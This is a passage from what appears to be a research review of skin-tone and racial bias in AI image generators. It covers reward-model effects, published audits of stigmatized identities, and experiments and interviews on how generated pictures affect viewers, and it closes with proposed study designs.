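The team classified race before and after, using CLIP and the Chicago portraits much as Bianchi and colleagues had. With the reward model HPS, 89.2 percent of the people who were not white at the start had become white by the end. The figure was 76.1 percent with ImageReward and 36.2 percent with CLIP as the reward model. People who were white at the start nearly always stayed white.

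The starting noise could explain some of this. Noise that produces an unusual picture may be unstable, so almost any change could return the generator to its default, a white person. To test this, the team also ran the program in reverse, lowering the score, and people who were not white mostly stayed that way. Drift toward the default alone should have made them white in both cases, so the reward models probably did push the images toward white people.

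Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest even when the text was negative, such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which rates how well a picture fits its text, ranked white people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

That last result is the most relevant to stigma. If a developer used VQAScore to choose among pictures for a devalued trait, it could favor pictures of Black people even if the generator itself were unbiased. HPS would instead favor pictures of white people. The choice of reward model could therefore contribute to either a light-skinned default or a link between dark skin and negative traits.

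The experiment measured perceived race, not skin tone, and it used three small, fast generators. It also doesn't show that Google or OpenAI used these reward models in the systems Balestri tested. A push toward white people can't explain the drop in lightness from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to XL.

### Which audits include stigmatized identities

Most of these audits tested race, gender or occupation, and their prompts overlap only slightly with the list of 93 stigmas.

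| Audit | Stigmatized identities other than race or ethnicity | How it judged skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Poverty, crime, "an illegal person" | By eye |
| Bloomberg | Inmates, drug dealers, low-paid workers | Pixels, Fitzpatrick scale |
| Ghosh and Caliskan | Nonbinary gender | By eye |
| Balestri | None | Pixels, Monk and Fitzpatrick scales |
| Mucher and colleagues | None as such, though some jobs are low-paid | Pixels, CIELAB |
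| OpenAI, 2025 | None among its published examples | Four categories, citing the Monk scale |

Audits of how image generators depict illness come mainly from medical research. Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* describes a study by Joerg and colleagues, who made 4,000 images in mid-2024 with Adobe Firefly, ChatGPT-4o, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The prompt was "Generate a photo of a person with" a given skin condition. The team rated skin tones on the Fitzpatrick scale and found that the images showed too few people with darker skin compared with US census figures.

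The pattern for skin disease is the opposite of the one for poverty and crime. The likely harm is erasure, because a dark-skinned patient may not find a picture that looks like them. But a comparison with the census can't show whether naming the disease in the prompt affected the skin tone in the pictures. Two dermatology residents judged only 15 percent of a sample of the pictures to be accurate, which means that many did not show the condition properly on skin of any color.

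The other audits have almost no results comparable with Wilson and colleagues' except on poverty and crime. Neither Balestri nor Mucher and colleagues included disability, mental illness, addiction or a criminal record in their prompts for Gemini, GPT Image, Imagen 4 and Flux. It is therefore still unknown whether these generators give people with such traits different skin tones from "a person". Researchers could test this by running the 93 stigmas and several control prompts on each generator.

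## Studies of viewers and of the people depicted

Some researchers study how generated pictures affect people by running experiments in which viewers see different sets of pictures and then answer questions about a social group. Others ask people what they think of pictures of their own group. None of the studies below varied skin tone separately from race or gender, so they provide only indirect evidence about skin-tone bias.

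### Similar faces and what viewers conclude from them

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) measures how alike Stable Diffusion XL makes people of the same race look, then tests whether such pictures change viewers' beliefs.

For the first part, they generated 1,000 pictures for each of six racial groups. A face-recognition network converted each picture into a vector, and the team calculated its average cosine similarity to the others in its group. White people looked the least alike and Middle Eastern people the most. The team then trained the generator further on FFHQ, the collection of internet photos that Thong and colleagues had measured. This reduced the average similarity from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino people.

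Errors by the face-recognition network could again account for some of the difference between groups. But the same network scored the pictures from both versions of the generator, so its errors can't easily explain the drop from 0.61 to 0.41. At least part of the sameness must come from the original generator, though measuring how much would require scores for real Middle Eastern faces.

These scores reflect the whole face, not skin tone specifically. AlDahoul and colleagues judged by eye that the Middle Eastern women in a small sample had almost identical skin tones. Their race classifier labeled most of the people generated for "poor" and "criminal" as Black, compared with 33 percent for "a photo of a person". That fits the darker skin that Wilson and colleagues measured for poverty in the same generator.

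AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered online experiments with native English speakers in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to see six pictures from the original generator or six from a version modified to show more variety. Participants described each picture and then estimated a percentage. For comparison, another 135 people per question estimated the percentage without seeing any pictures.

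| Estimate requested | Original pictures | More varied pictures | Effect of original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | Not significant |
| Share of US accountants, math scientists or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men, three women | Increase |
| Share of Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six men with beards | Men with varying facial hair | Increase |
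| Share of Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | Six women with head coverings | Three with, three without | Increase |

The more varied pictures reduced bias on all four questions. It made no significant difference whether the team told participants that an AI or an artist had made the pictures.

The first question, the closest to skin tone, is the only one on which the original pictures had no significant effect. Participants may already have expected most people in those jobs to be White, in which case they learned nothing new from six more White faces. The team planned a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of 0.5 standard deviations, so they could also have missed a smaller one.

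It is also debatable whether the varied pictures made people less biased about race. Only one of the six people in that set was White, a far smaller share than in the US population. If participants lowered their estimates after seeing it, they may have moved away from the true figure. The paper counts this as a reduction in bias, but it shows only that the pictures influenced the estimates.

In the two experiments about Middle Eastern people, participants also described the skin tone of each person they saw, but the final questions were about beards and head coverings. The experiments therefore can't show whether seeing six people with similar complexions leads viewers to think that a whole group has that complexion. Participants also answered right after looking at the pictures, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

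### Tests of implicit bias

AlDahoul and colleagues asked about the same trait that the pictures showed. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pictures of people at work affect a more general stereotype, the association of men with brilliance.

Researchers recruited 1,881 US adults for three studies and told them they were evaluating a prototype image generator. Participants chose prompts from a menu and saw four pictures for each one. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled how many showed women and how many showed men. Participants who were shown people, rather than only objects, saw 48 pictures of them, covering six jobs associated with men, such as physicist, and six associated with women, such as nurse.

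Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they sort words. The score is positive if someone sorts faster when words for men share a key with words such as "genius". Sim and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the groups in the table, which shows each group's average score. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.35.

| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
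|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None | | 0.18 | |
| All four people match the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three of four match the stereotype | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Seeing only stereotypical pictures did not increase implicit bias. The confidence interval makes an increase of more than 0.16 standard deviations unlikely, so any immediate effect is probably small. Sim and colleagues suggest that the bias was already too strong for a short exposure to increase it, which resembles the most likely explanation for the result about White chefs and journalists.

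Pictures that contradicted the stereotype had a less consistent effect. Compared with pictures of objects, they reduced bias by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study and by a nonsignificant 0.13 in the second, but bias was slightly higher in the third. On average, they reduced bias by about 0.11 across the three studies, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect may be zero. Sim and colleagues suspect that participants in the third study, held in February 2025, were tired of news about diversity and AI, but they did not test this.

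In the first two studies, the researchers also asked participants directly whether they associated brilliance with men. The pictures had no significant effect on the answers in the first study. More frequent users of image generators held more sexist views, but this doesn't show that the generators caused those views.

Sim and colleagues' experiment found no increase in implicit bias after exposure to biased AI output, but the introduction to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* cites it for the claim that such exposure "measurably increases implicit bias". The experiment also can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of race, because the researchers controlled only the gender of the people depicted and let their apparent race vary.

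### Effects on people's choices

Generated images might change viewers' choices without changing their general beliefs. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this with 100 participants. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photos of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then repeatedly viewed sets of three Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, for 1.5 seconds per set, and repeated the task. White men made up 85 percent of the generated managers.

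White men's share of choices rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. In a control group that saw abstract fractal patterns, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations. Glickman and Sharot replicated the finding but did not test how long the effect lasts.

This is the clearest evidence that pictures that over-represent one group can increase an existing bias. However, the choice was hypothetical, and the task was about exactly what the pictures had shown. Effects seem more reliable in such cases, as with the questions about beards, than when viewers have to generalize from pictures of physicists to an idea about brilliance. Pictures of dark-skinned homeless people might therefore change viewers' guesses about who is homeless more easily than their general attitude to dark-skinned people.

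Guesses about who belongs in a role can still affect decisions. Sim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) in which people who saw stereotypical image search results for an occupation favored men in hiring more than did people who saw less stereotypical results. The equivalent for stigma would be a landlord who is more likely to suspect that a dark-skinned applicant has a criminal record.

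People also affect which generated pictures others see. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults on how users choose among pictures. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotypical. Making them aware of stereotypes wasn't enough to stop them from choosing stereotypical pictures that seemed harmless. If the same is true of skin tone, published pictures could be more or less skewed than the raw output that audits measure.

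### Comparing people's expectations with computed similarity

In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) showed 133 crowdworkers from several continents 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated for "a front-facing photo of a person". Each worker chose 20 and arranged them in eight rows, from most to least like what they had expected, with one picture each in the top and bottom rows.

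The team also calculated each picture's average cosine similarity to the other 49. A high score means the picture is typical of what the generator produces for the prompt. Typical pictures mostly did not match what people expected. The picture that participants most often placed in the top two rows ranked 40th of 50 in similarity. Participants often placed the picture that ranked third in similarity in the bottom row (39 did so).

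Ghosh and colleagues take this as evidence of a large gap between users' expectations and the generator's output. But the two rankings measure different things, since a picture can be unusual for the generator and still be what a user had in mind. The participants also disagreed. The most popular picture for the top row got only 14 of 133 votes, so no single picture could have met most people's expectations. They agreed more about what a person should not look like, with 39 putting the same picture last.

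### What people say about pictures of themselves

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Eight were women, three were men and three were nonbinary. Each looked at two sets of 50 pictures that were supposed to show people like them, for example "a person from Egypt" and "a woman from Egypt".

Skin color came up in a complaint about erasure. A man from Argentina thought the pictures of Argentinians were too uniform and said, "We have black and brown people". A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody like himself in either set of Canadians. Measuring skin tone could have supported the first complaint but might have missed the second, because Asian and white people can have similar complexions.

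Most of the other complaints were about things that a color measurement ignores. The pictures showed Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis as poor villagers, Egyptians among pyramids and Chinese people in face masks. Women from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela objected to sexualized pictures. For "a woman from Venezuela", 8 of the 50 pictures were black squares, which Stable Diffusion displays when its filter classifies a picture as too sexual to show. The interviewee was so angry that she could not talk for the first few minutes of the ranking task. An audit like that of Wilson and colleagues would leave those squares out of the data because they contain no skin to measure.

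Some interviewees didn't expect the generator to represent everyone equally. A man from an Indian city accepted that most of the pictures would show rural people, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had hoped to see one or two people like himself. A woman from an Indigenous minority in Bangladesh was upset to find nobody from her community. Even if a generator exactly matched the share of a group that makes up 1 percent of a population, about 60 percent of sets of 50 pictures would include nobody from that group (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). A generator would have to over-represent very small groups for their members to see themselves regularly.

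In one case, the computed scores clearly supported what people said. The nonbinary interviewees felt that the generator treated nonbinary people as a variation on women, or "women-lite", as one put it. Pictures of nonbinary people had similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.78 with pictures of women, but only 0.38 to 0.46 with pictures of men.

In another case, Ghosh and colleagues say the similarity scores confirm an observation when they don't. The Venezuelan interviewee said of the women in her pictures, "They all have the same nose!" A British nonbinary interviewee also thought that many of the people in one set looked identical. Ghosh and colleagues describe the images within these two sets as highly similar, with scores of 0.62 to 0.79 and 0.60 to 0.77. But the scores for "a person", a set they describe as showing variation, were higher, at 0.67 to 0.83, so by this measure the two sets were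 slightly more varied than the pictures of people in general.

The interviewees may still have been right, because a set of whole pictures can get a moderate score even if every face has the same nose. Skin-tone measurements can also miss this kind of similarity, as they did with the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Disabled people and other stigmatized groups

Most of the prompts in these interviews named a nationality or gender, and few matched the list of 93 stigmas. Disability is a larger part of that list, with 11 entries. Ghosh and colleagues cite Mack and colleagues (2024), who found that generators equate disability with wheelchairs. An audit of skin tone would not detect this stereotype, because a wheelchair doesn't affect the measured skin tone.

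The nonbinary interviewees likewise complained mainly about faces and gender, not complexion. Ghosh and colleagues also mention a *WIRED* report that other generators tend to give nonbinary people short lilac or purple hair. They quote a writer who worries that young people may conclude from such pictures that there is a correct way to look nonbinary. That would be a harm of homogenization through hairstyle rather than skin tone.

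The harms a study finds also depend on whom researchers ask. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by Qadri and colleagues (2023) in which Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants objected that pictures of South Asians looked Indian, while Indian participants did not raise this. Similarly, light-skinned people with depression might find nothing wrong with pictures that show only light skin. A study that recruits by diagnosis alone could easily include too few of the people most likely to notice the problem.

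### Weighing experiments against interviews

Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences between groups of viewers to the pictures. But the experiments used short exposures and measured the effects soon afterward. In ordinary life, people see generated pictures over months or years, mixed with photos and often without knowing which is which. Small effects could add up over that time, or they could fade before the person sees the next picture.

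Interviews reveal harms that researchers might not have thought to measure, such as distress at the black squares, but they can't show how common these reactions are. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed at most two people per country and say they don't treat anyone's comments as representative of a culture. They also asked participants directly whether they saw themselves in the pictures, which may have encouraged criticism. Still, an interviewee's distress is direct evidence of harm to that person, even without evidence that other viewers have become more prejudiced.

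No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured skin tone in generated pictures of stigmatized people and then tested how differences in it affect viewers' beliefs. Researchers could test this by generating people for a prompt such as "a person who has a criminal record", making a lighter and a darker version of each face, and randomly assigning viewers to see the lighter or the darker versions. Facial features, clothing and lighting would have to stay the same, because people judge skin to be darker when they think a person is Black. Viewers could then estimate what share of people with a criminal record have dark skin, or choose between applicants for an apartment, immediately and again some weeks later.

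Researchers would need more participants to detect a smaller effect. Sim and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 would require nearly 1,600 per group. A sensible first test would therefore be the largest measured difference, the 20-point gap in lightness between "working class or poor" and the control in Stable Diffusion XL. The average gap for all 93 identities is less than 1 point, which is probably too small for viewers to notice.

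Testing homogenization would require another design, in which the two groups of viewers see sets of pictures with the same average skin tone, but one group's set varies more in tone. Viewers could then estimate how much skin tone varies among people with the stigma. Researchers could also ask people who have the stigma whether they feel represented by each set, to learn whether the difference in variation matters to them.
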